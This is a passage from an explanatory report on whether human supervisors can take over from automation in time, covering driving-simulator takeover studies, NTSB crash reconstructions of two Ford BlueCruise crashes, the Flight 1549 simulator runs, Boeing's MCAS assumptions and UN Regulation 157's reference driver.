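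The type of hazard had the largest effect on how people drove. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while crash scenes led to faster and steadier ones. Secondary tasks had smaller effects on control of the car, and the signals from the body and brain varied less predictably with the task. A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, since it may be sensible to keep braking until a pedestrian has crossed. But the result makes it doubtful that a single readiness score for a driver would hold for whatever hazard came next.

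Azimi and colleagues therefore want monitoring systems to assess the road and the driver together. For example, if a car has detected a pedestrian on the left, it can check whether the driver has looked left, and warn earlier if the driver hasn't. This could make a requested handover safer, but it would help much less after a silent failure, because a car that has not detected the pedestrian cannot check whether the driver has looked towards them.

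## Measuring whether a supervisor can take over in time

A driver who understands a hazard still needs time to respond to it. Researchers mostly measure this time by putting people in driving simulators and asking them to take over.

### A typical experiment

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a typical experiment. It has the same design as the Delft study of spare capacity, in which 57 drivers each took over nine times. The driver sits in front of three screens showing the view from a car on a two-lane motorway. After a ten-minute practice drive, the automation drives at 100 km/h while the driver does a memory task.

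At a random moment 30 to 60 seconds later, the car beeps three times and displays "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. A crash is blocking the lane seven seconds ahead, or about 194 metres at this speed. The driver has to drop the task, take control, pull out to the left, pass the crash and return to the right-hand lane. When the car is stable again, the driver hands control back to the automation.

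The simulator records the takeover time, the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and the shortest time to collision. Time to collision is the number of seconds left before impact if nothing changes, calculated by dividing the gap to the obstacle by the speed at which the car is closing it. After each takeover, drivers rate how satisfied and how worried they were, and say how much more or less time they would have liked.

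Drivers in simulator studies know that a request to take over is coming within a minute or so, which probably makes them faster than an ordinary driver who has gone months without one. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over than the first. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so their results include repeat takeovers. But drivers may also feel less need to hurry in a simulator, because nobody can get hurt.

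### When a takeover ends

Everyone starts the clock at the request, but researchers stop it at different points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one driver's takeover goes like this:

| Seconds after the request | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | The driver's hands return to the wheel |
| 2.5 | The driver makes the first deliberate steering movement |
| 5 | The car completes the lane change |
| 7 | The car would have reached the crash |

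The same takeover lasted 1.5 seconds when measured to the return of the driver's hands to the wheel, 2.5 seconds to the first deliberate input, and 5 seconds to stable control. Returning the hands to the wheel is largely a reflex, and a 2026 review by Liang and colleagues cites two studies in which the time it took varied little between situations. The first deliberate input comes later because the driver has to look at the road and choose between braking and steering. Stable control comes later still because the driver must finish the manoeuvre.

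In their experiment, Liang and colleagues split the takeover buffer, the time left after the first deliberate input, into two parts. The safety buffer is the time the driver spends getting out of danger, until the car has changed lanes or stopped slowing down. The comfort buffer is the rest. The driver in the table has a safety buffer of 2.5 seconds and a comfort buffer of 2 seconds.

Even researchers who agree to time the first deliberate input may detect it differently. The usual sign is a two-degree turn of the steering wheel, but some researchers measure the wheel's acceleration instead or accept any input at all. A quick response can also be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

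### From under a second to 25 seconds

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from studies with 4,556 participants in total. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers must have varied even more, because each figure is an average over a group.

Much of this range comes from differences in what the experimenters asked people to do. In one study, drivers only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In the study with the 19.79-second average, the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to rush.

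Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. The 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At that speed, the fastest had travelled about 60 metres before taking control and the slowest about 800. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

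Eriksson warned against applying results from emergencies to ordinary handovers. If a car gives drivers only seven seconds' notice before a planned motorway exit, they may feel rushed and swerve or brake harshly. Those reactions are acceptable when they avoid a crash, but in a planned handover they would create a danger.

Takeover times are shorter in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The real and simulated takeovers differed in the drivers, the situations and the reasons for taking over, so the shorter times may not mean that simulators slow people down.

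The averages also usually leave out drivers who never responded, because researchers had no response time to record for them. These drivers are among those who matter most. A study in which one driver in 20 slept through the request to take over could still report an average of two seconds.

### Urgency, traffic, side tasks and age

Some experiments change one condition and keep the rest the same, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of that condition. Zhang and colleagues averaged these comparisons:

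| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A visual task with nothing to hold | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Having taken over once before | 1.00 second faster |

The estimates for traffic and anticipation are less certain, because each comes from no more than five studies.

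Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. If there is no hurry, they may sensibly check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the controls. Takeover time therefore depends on how quickly a driver wants to act as well as how quickly the driver can. This makes it hard to predict takeover times in an emergency from relaxed tests, or the reverse.

Holding a phone slows drivers' takeovers mainly because they have to put it down first. In one experiment, moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent, and suggest showing films or messages on a mounted screen instead.

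Mental workload had no clear effect on takeover time across the studies, but it can still harm the takeover. In the 57-driver experiment, Liang and colleagues found that harder memory tasks left drivers closer to a collision and more worried about having one, though nobody in the experiment crashed. Denser traffic had broader effects, making drivers brake harder, steer more sharply and feel they had less time, even though the time budget was always seven seconds.

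Traffic also seems to matter more than age. Liang and colleagues reproduce results from a 2016 study by Körber and colleagues, in which drivers with no side task had to take over urgently:

| Traffic | Younger drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 seconds | 2.41 seconds |
| Medium | 3.32 seconds | 3.41 seconds |
| Heavy | 3.52 seconds | 3.41 seconds |

Heavy traffic added about a second in both groups, while the difference between the groups was never more than 0.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age either, although some of their studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people have slower reactions in simple tests, but they may make up for this by driving more cautiously, taking over promptly even when they could wait, or by getting less absorbed in a side task. Few experiments have included drivers over 80, so this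 result may not apply to them.

### When more time stops helping

Experiments most often give drivers a time budget of seven seconds to take over, and Mercedes-Benz gives them ten on the road. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that recommended budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Eight of them recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one. Those eight suggest that drivers benefit from more time, but they cannot show how much is enough.

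Liang and colleagues propose that takeover quality improves as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, peaks, and then slowly declines. Extra seconds beyond the peak add little safety because the driver has already done everything useful. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm, or go back to what they were doing. In one experiment with a two-stage warning, drivers paid more attention to their side task with a nine-second interval than with a seven-second one.

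The evidence that too much warning time makes takeovers worse is much weaker than the evidence that adding time to short warnings improves them. Most of the evidence for harm concerns efficiency and how drivers feel, which varies. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving*, concluded that earlier requests lead to safer responses. Designers should therefore worry more about giving too little time than too much, at least until someone tests long warning times on drivers who have learned to ignore early requests.

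### What the average conceals

Liang and colleagues' review includes a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues in which older drivers were reading when the takeover request came. They took a mean of 4.33 seconds to take over (standard deviation 1.84). A budget of seven seconds looks comfortable compared with that mean.

To estimate how many drivers would take over too late, we have to assume a shape for the distribution of takeover times. These times usually have a long tail of slow responses, as does a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution fitted the averages from different studies better than an ordinary bell curve did. To use it here, we also have to assume that it fits the times of individual drivers.

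The parameters of the distribution follow from the mean and standard deviation:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) ≈ 0.166, so σ ≈ 0.407

μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.383

The next step is to work out how many standard deviations the budget lies above the average on the logarithmic scale. For seven seconds, this is

(ln 7 − 1.383) / 0.407 ≈ 1.38,

and about 8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. For ten seconds the result is 2.26, and about 1% lies beyond it. The same calculation works for any other time:

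| Seconds after the request | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|
| 3 | 76% |
| 4.33 (the mean) | 42% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 | 8% |
| 10 | 1% |

If a designer set the time budget equal to the mean, 42% of these drivers would run out of time before doing anything. Even with seven seconds, 16% would have less than one second left to brake or change lanes. These percentages depend on the spread as well as the mean. If the standard deviation were halved and the mean stayed the same, fewer than 1% of drivers would need more than seven seconds.

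The 1% figure for ten seconds is the less reliable of the two main results because it depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail. An ordinary bell curve would give nearly the same result for seven seconds (7%), but only 0.1% for ten. Researchers would need to test a very large number of drivers to find out which ten-second figure is more accurate.

The 8% could also be too high. Li and colleagues' test was not urgent, and people who had only seven seconds to avoid a crash would probably have acted faster. But if the researchers excluded anyone who never responded, the true share would be higher. A driver who missed the budget would not necessarily crash, because a Level 3 car that follows the UNECE rules begins an automatic stop if nobody takes over.

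### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines what drivers do in their own cars. Its dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers of 99 car models with partial automation (Level 2). Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off, and combines video of the road with data on speed, steering and pedals.

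In many of these takeovers, drivers switched the system off to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, not in response to danger. Wang and Zhou removed those clips and kept 6,206 in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The median interval was 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake usually switches the system off, so in many cases this order reflects how the car works rather than the driver's foresight. In a simulator, researchers can time the driver's response from the takeover request. On the road there is often no request, and timing from the moment the automation switches off can mislead because the driver may already have responded.

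In 2,031 cases from the clips, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

This does not mean that the drivers made things worse. Braking takes time to have an effect, as a simple example shows. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, so that the time to collision is four seconds. It starts to rise only if

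braking > (closing speed)² / gap = 10² / 40 = 2.5 metres per second squared,

assuming that the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. A driver who brakes at 2 metres per second squared is doing the right thing, but a second later the time to collision has fallen to about 3.9 seconds. Wang and Zhou also cannot say what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

The result shows that the danger doesn't end when the driver first touches the brake. Wang and Zhou estimate that the car took a median of 2.1 seconds to stop closing on the vehicle ahead or regain its earlier margin, and more than five seconds in about a quarter of cases. A time budget that covers only the takeover time would leave out this recovery time.

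The sample is large but not representative. Some recordings come from the researchers' driving around Tampa, Florida, and the rest from volunteers who use openpilot, open-source driving software that people can add to their cars. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot was only recording while the carmaker's own system drove. Some people contributed far more clips than others, and most of the driving was in North America. People who install such software may know more about the limits of automation than the average car owner.

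Selecting the clips also took judgement. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, their labels matched the first ones for 79.4% of the clips. The most serious limitation is that ADAS-TO includes a clip only if the automation switched off. It may therefore miss drivers who should have taken over but never did, so it cannot show how often supervision fails.

### When no request starts the clock

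Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was plainly visible on the video but was missing from the car's recorded data or appeared there late or inconsistently. A silent failure could look like this, but the recordings do not show whether a sensor, the software or something else was responsible.

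Few takeover experiments test failures in which the system issues no takeover request. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from such tests. In studies that included both conditions, drivers were 0.58 seconds faster with a request. That difference probably understates the delay on the road, because the experimenters started timing at an event that the driver could see. On the road, a driver may need several seconds to realise that something is wrong.

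In the earlier example, a car travelling at 75 mph is 200 metres from a stopped vehicle, about six seconds from impact. The driver can see the vehicle throughout. If the automation normally brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, it should start braking about 187 metres away. Until then, a car that has failed to detect the vehicle behaves exactly like one that has detected it. To stop in time by braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the driver must start about 80 metres away. The car travels between those two points in 3.2 seconds, and in that time the driver has to notice that it isn't slowing down, stop trusting it and brake. Many attentive drivers in Volvo's test-track experiments failed to do so.

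George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested silent failures. At Delft, 24 people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel, but had no pedals. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane country road and overtook slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane. At some point in each of eight automated drives, it steered towards a motorcycle without warning and would have hit it unless the driver intervened.

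George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the steering between the driver and the automation. With shared control, both push on the wheel all the time, and the driver can feel which way the automation is pushing. With traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver pushes hard enough, then stops steering completely. It starts to take over again once the driver has eased off for more than a second.

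Drivers reacted faster with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and needed less force on the wheel. Their minimum time to collision with the motorcycle was also longer, by 0.35 standard deviations. A driver whose hands are already working with the wheel may notice a wrong movement sooner and need only a small correction.

The difference in reaction time could partly come from how George and colleagues measured it. They started timing when the automation began to swerve. With shared control, they stopped when the driver and the automation pushed in opposite directions, but with traded control they stopped when the automation released the wheel. Time to collision doesn't have this problem, and it shows a much smaller advantage.

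The experiment also gave drivers an easier task than real supervision. George and colleagues had warned them that the system might cause collisions, and a failure occurred in every automated drive, so failures could not have been very surprising after the first few. Holding the wheel would not necessarily help someone who had driven for months without a failure, as Volvo found on its test track.

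George and colleagues also asked participants whether they had felt sufficiently in control. The researchers expected people who reacted faster to report feeling more in control, but those who reacted later tended to do so, which may be because the bigger correction a late reaction calls for makes a driver feel more powerful. A carmaker therefore could not rely on customers' confidence to judge whether they would intervene in time.

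### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

A fixed time budget has to suit both a driver watching an empty road and one holding a phone in heavy traffic. Liang and colleagues recommend that the car instead predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a takeover buffer.

In an experiment with 57 drivers, takeovers went best when the buffer, the time left after the driver's first deliberate input, was five or six seconds. Drivers then braked less sharply and felt safer and more satisfied, and six seconds was hardly better than five. But every driver had seven seconds to take over, so only those who acted within about two seconds had a buffer that long. They may have done well because they were quick or skilled, so the experiment doesn't show that a slow driver would do equally well if the car provided the same buffer.

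Drivers also said how much time they would have preferred, and most wanted more than seven seconds. From their answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule:

- If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, add 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer, add 5.30 seconds.

For the older drivers who had been reading, a predicted time of 4.33 seconds would give a budget of 9.63 seconds. Under the same log-normal assumption, about 1.5% of them would still miss it. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted time of 3 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4.

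The adaptive rule's time budgets were on average 13% closer to what drivers said they wanted than a fixed budget of seven seconds. This is a weak test because most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of eight or nine might have done just as well. None of the participants experienced an adaptive budget, so nobody yet knows whether it would make their takeovers safer.

An adaptive system would also need enough warning. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 320 metres in 9.63 seconds, so the system would have to recognise the problem from at least that far away. Better sensors or messages from other vehicles could help. Slowing down could too, since a car takes six seconds to cover 200 metres at 120 km/h but nine at 80 km/h. None of this helps when another car suddenly cuts in. Liang and colleagues intend their method for less urgent situations, and it cannot help with a silent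 failure.

To predict the takeover time, the car would need to know about the traffic and the reason for the request, as well as several things about the driver:

| What the car would need to know | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the hands and feet are near the controls | Sensors in the wheel and pedals | They do not show whether the driver understands the situation |
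| Where the driver is looking | A camera | Poor light or a blocked view |
| How tired or mentally busy the driver is | Heart rate and similar signals | Movement and other interference |
| Age, experience and past takeovers | A questionnaire or stored records | They say little about the driver's state at that moment |

In their review, Liang and colleagues consider the position of the hands and feet a well-tested predictor. They describe gaze inconsistently, as ready for use in one passage and as an emerging measure in another. Heart rate and similar signals are further from practical use.

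A prediction can also be right on average but too short for the drivers who need the most time. A car that always predicted 4.33 seconds for older drivers who were reading would underestimate the time needed by 42% of them and rely on the buffer to cover the difference. To do better, it would have to identify a driver who was about to take eight seconds. It would have to do this at the first real takeover request after months of driving, whereas most experiments have recorded people who had just practised.

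## How investigators test whether intervention was possible

In an avoidability analysis, investigators reconstruct the last seconds before an accident and replace the real person with an imaginary one who is alert and acts as specified. If the imaginary person would also have crashed, inattention is not enough to explain the accident.

### From the recorders to a margin

Investigators first establish the timeline. A modern car has several recorders, each with its own clock and gaps. In the two Ford crashes, the airbag module held speed, pedal and steering data, and the camera module held gaze data, each for five seconds. A separate program sent Ford a message whenever the driver's gaze status or an alert changed. The NTSB had to align these clocks before it could say how long before impact an alert came.

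Investigators then work out when the hazard came into view by measuring the longest clear line of sight along the road and dividing it by the vehicle's speed. This gives an upper limit on the time available, because a driver may see a pair of lights well before being able to tell that they belong to a stationary car.

Investigators then use evidence of where the person was looking to establish how much of the available time the person used. Where the person looked does not change how much time was available.

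Finally, investigators add up the time a realistic person needs to notice, decide and act, and compare the total with the time available. For a driver who brakes to a stop behind a stationary car, the sum is

time needed = response time + speed / (2 × braking).

The second term is the extra time the driver must allow for braking, calculated at the original speed. At 74.7 mph (33.4 metres per second) with hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, it is 2.4 seconds.

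The response time is the hardest number to choose. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead, just after drivers had looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed, while those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and sometimes crashed. American highway engineers allow 2.5 seconds when they design sight lines, to cover slower drivers.

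A driver who has too little time to avoid a crash may still have enough to make it less severe. The speed at impact follows from

(impact speed)² = (initial speed)² − 2 × braking × (distance − initial speed × response time),

and if the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time. The NTSB did a similar calculation for automatic braking. A car that starts braking 146 feet from an obstacle can just stop from 62 mph. From 74 mph it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. A study of American crash data by Doecke and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. "Could not have avoided it" is therefore a long way from "could have made no difference".

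### San Antonio: twelve seconds of clear road

The road in San Antonio was straight, dry and lit, and the NTSB measured a clear view of the stopped Honda from 1,300 feet away. At 74.7 mph, the Ford covered that distance in about 12 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 | The car warned the driver to look at the road |
| 12 | The Honda came into clear view |
| 8 | The car warned the driver again |
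| 5 to 0 | The driver looked at the console three times, for 4 seconds in total, and at the road three times, for 1 second in total |
| 0.2 | The driver's last look at the road began |

One passage of the NTSB's report puts the driver's total time looking at the road at 0.4 seconds, but the glances listed in the report add up to one second. Either time is too short for him to have recognised the Honda and responded. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

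Even with a slow response of 2.5 seconds, a driver needed 4.9 seconds to stop, so 12 seconds appears to be more than enough. The second warning also came early enough, because the Ford was about 267 metres from the Honda when it sounded and needed about 163 metres to stop.

However, the driver also had to recognise that the Honda was not moving. The NTSB thinks that the main clue would have been looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. Looming is almost imperceptible at long range. For an object of width W at distance d, approached at speed v, the image grows at a rate of roughly

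W × v / d².

Hoffmann and Mortimer found in the 1990s that people begin to judge closing speed when this rate reaches about 0.003 radians per second. The Honda was about 1.75 metres wide, so the Ford's driver would have reached that threshold about 140 metres away, or 4.2 seconds before impact. If a driver responded only to looming, the result would have depended on fractions of a second:

| Response time | Time needed to stop | Result with 4.2 seconds available |
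|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 3.9 seconds | The car stops about 10 metres short |
| 2 seconds | 4.4 seconds | Impact at about 22 mph |
| 2.5 seconds | 4.9 seconds | Impact at about 41 mph |

This calculation is pessimistic because the driver could also have steered into another lane and probably had other clues. Police footage shows the Honda's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB also examined the bulbs and found that one filament had stretched, which happens when a crash jolts a filament that is already hot, so a brake light or parking light was on at impact. But neither the Ford's driver nor a witness remembered seeing any lights.

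The NTSB concluded that the driver had "adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and initiate an evasive maneuver". The calculation supports this conclusion, which does not imply that an attentive driver would certainly have avoided the Honda. There is a stronger case that the driver could have reduced the severity of the crash. Even the driver in the table who was slowest to react would have hit the Honda at close to the speed at which Doecke and colleagues put the risk of serious injury below 1%. That figure is an average, and an old car struck from behind might protect its driver less well than most, but braking late would still have been much better than not braking.

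The module that should have stored what the car detected on the road recorded nothing about this crash, so investigators can't tell whether its sensors ever detected the Honda. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was to blame for the missing data, although the car's hazard lights were working afterwards. The missing data matters much less for judging the driver than for judging the car, because investigators can work out the driver's sight line from the road itself.

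### Philadelphia: a view that another car may have blocked

In Philadelphia, the road curved and passed over a slight crest, so the NTSB could establish a clear view of only 524 feet to the stopped Hyundai Elantra. The speed of the Ford made a large difference to how long that view lasted:

| | At 71 mph (the Ford's speed) | At 45 mph (the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the Elantra in view | 5.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
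| Time left when looming becomes noticeable | 4.3 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time needed to stop, with a 1.5-second response | 3.8 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Time needed to stop, with a 2.5-second response | 4.8 seconds | 3.9 seconds |

The first row comes from the NTSB, and the other rows use the San Antonio assumptions. At 45 mph, even a slow driver could have stopped. At 71 mph, a quick driver could have stopped, but a slow driver who waited for looming could not.

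All these figures hold only if nothing stood between the Ford and the Elantra. But the Hyundai that swerved around the stopped cars, a Genesis, had been travelling ahead of the Ford in the same lane. Crash researchers use the term "cut-out" for cases where the vehicle ahead moves aside and suddenly reveals an obstacle. If the Genesis was hiding the Elantra, the Ford's driver had less than five seconds to react, however closely she was watching.

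The Ford's BlueCruise module did record this crash, but it kept only the last two seconds of data. It registered a moving vehicle at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact. At 2.0 seconds, that vehicle was 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right, and the Elantra was 209 feet ahead. The NTSB concluded that the moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, already in the centre lane and just beyond the Elantra. The Ford's sensors did not register a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact.

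The Genesis had therefore left the Ford's lane at least two seconds before the crash, but nobody knows when it began to move. If the Elantra came into view three seconds before impact, a driver who braked 1.5 seconds later would have hit it at about 41 mph. If it came into view only two seconds before impact, the same driver would have hit it at about 63 mph. A few more seconds of stored data could have shown when the Genesis began to move.

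The NTSB acknowledged that it could not tell whether this was a cut-out. In its analysis, the agency found that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to detect the hazard and at least start to avoid it. In its formal conclusion, it said the driver had "adequate opportunity", omitting the condition about speed, but listed speeding among the reasons she did not respond. The evidence better supports the conditional finding. A sober driver who was watching the road could probably have avoided the Elantra at the speed limit, but it is uncertain whether they could have at 71 mph.

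The likely benefit of a slower impact is also harder to estimate here than in San Antonio. The driver of the broken-down Prius was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver was getting out. Injury figures for people inside cars are a poor guide to injuries among people on foot.

Gaze data could not explain why the driver failed to respond, because the monitoring camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Blood tests gave a clearer explanation. A hospital sample taken about three and a half hours after the crash contained 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to get a blood level of 0.105, then estimated the level at the time of the crash by assuming it had fallen by 0.01 to 0.025 an hour since then. The result was 0.14 to 0.19, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes that a driver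 is impaired. Investigators leave out such impairment when they test whether intervention was possible, because they are asking what a fit driver could have done.

### The drivers just ahead

Both crashes offer a comparison that needs no assumptions about response times, since another driver had met the same stopped cars moments earlier.

In San Antonio, a woman was driving a Chevrolet Cruze in the centre lane at what she estimated was 65 to 70 mph. When she came upon the Honda, she moved quickly into the right-hand lane without jerking the wheel. She saw the crash in her mirror between 5 and 15 seconds later, by her varying estimates. From this gap, the NTSB inferred that the Cruze had not been hiding the Honda from the Ford. It cites her lane change as evidence that the Ford's driver could also have started to avoid the Honda.

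Her account is good evidence that a driver could avoid the Honda, but not that it was easy. She says she only narrowly missed it, despite the long line of sight. She also had two advantages over a driver whose car has been steering itself for several minutes. She was controlling her own speed, and she may already have been thinking about moving right because she was preparing to leave at the next exit.

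The Genesis driver in Philadelphia swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers, without being hurt. This shows that a driver could see the hazard in time to act, but not that a driver could act safely. An investigator who considered only whether she hit the stopped cars would record a success. Nobody knows how fast she was going when she began to swerve, or how closely she had been watching. The driver of a Toyota in the centre lane also reported seeing a stopped car with its hazard lights on, although he did not have to avoid it until the Ford pushed it into his path.

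These comparisons depend on which drivers happened to be on the road and spoke to investigators. Two or three drivers can prove that a response was possible, but they cannot show what proportion of drivers would have managed it.

### Flight 1549, with and without time to think

Air accident investigators can recreate an event in a simulator with real pilots. The NTSB did this after US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese in 2009 and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The captain landed the Airbus on the Hudson River and everyone survived, but the NTSB wanted to know whether he could have reached a runway instead.

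Pilots flew the scenario at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse, in an engineering simulator set to match the weather, weight and flight path. Of 20 attempts to reach an airport, the investigators discarded five because of poor data or malfunctions. The pilots in the remaining 15 turned towards an airport immediately after the engines failed, and eight landed successfully:

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
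|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

These pilots knew in advance what would happen and how they would respond, whereas the real crew had to discover that both engines had failed, stabilise the aircraft and consider the options. The investigators therefore also tried a return to runway 13 after a 35-second delay, to allow time for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, but that attempt failed.

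This result is weak evidence that the captain could not have returned, though people often cite it as proof. The NTSB reports only one delayed attempt, and two of the seven immediate attempts at the same runway also failed, so a single failure could have happened without any delay. The physics is better evidence. According to the airline's checklist, the aircraft loses about 1,600 feet per minute in its best glide, so it would descend roughly 930 feet during a 35-second delay. Flight 1549 never climbed above about 3,060 feet, and it was flying away from the runway until it turned.

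The captain told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he fell short of the runway. Airbus wrote in its submission, quoted in MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), that a return to runway 13 was "technically feasible" but that the river seemed the most appropriate decision. CBS News pointed out that the captain would have had to decide at once, without being able to know whether a return would succeed. The NTSB endorsed his choice of the river over an attempt to reach an airport, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

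An action can therefore be physically possible and still be a poor decision. Even forewarned pilots succeeded in only eight of 15 attempts, which would be alarming odds for a flight above a city. An avoidability analysis based only on whether the aircraft could have reached the runway would have faulted a captain who saved everyone on board.

### The pilots Boeing expected

Designers do a form of avoidability analysis before any accident when they assume that a person will catch a failure. If they are wrong, they may approve a system that is more dangerous than they think.

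Boeing relied on such assumptions for MCAS, a function of the 737 MAX that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The NTSB then examined Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

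| What Boeing assumed | What happened in flight |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls | The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times, but did not fully counter the last few movements |
| Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level, even after apparently switching off the electric trim |
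| Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls | The Ethiopian captain began about three seconds after the first movement ended, and corrected only part of it |
| Trained crews would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved | Neither crew carried out the procedure at the first movement |

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, which used the word "immediate" without giving a number of seconds. Boeing had also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it had simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, without the sensor fault that might cause it. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn. The airline crews also had a control column that shook to warn of a stall and warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so they had to work out which problem to deal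 with first.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers examine every alert that could accompany a failure and that the FAA develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA and industry study had already recommended better methods in 2002.

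Boeing's mistake was similar to timing the return to LaGuardia without a delay. In both cases, pilots in the simulator faced a clearer problem than the real crews had. Unlike Boeing, the investigators of flight 1549 noticed this and added a 35-second delay.

This criticism does not establish that the accidents were unavoidable. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB's chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several unwanted movements, the captain used the cut-out switches to stop the electric trim, and the crew completed the flight by trimming manually. But that crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed either. The captain switched the trim back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again.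 Survival was possible, but a safe design should not have depended on every crew working out how to stop the trim.

### Model drivers

Regulators and developers of automated cars need a comparison they can apply to thousands of situations, so they use a reference driver model, which specifies a driver in numbers.

UN Regulation No. 157 uses one to decide which collisions a Level 3 car must be able to avoid. The standard is a competent and careful human driver. In the regulation's guidance, this driver responds to a car that cuts in from the next lane as follows:

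| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The driver can perceive the cut-in | Once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane |
| The driver assesses the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| The driver moves on to braking | 0.75 seconds |
| The brakes build up to full force | 0.6 seconds |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared |

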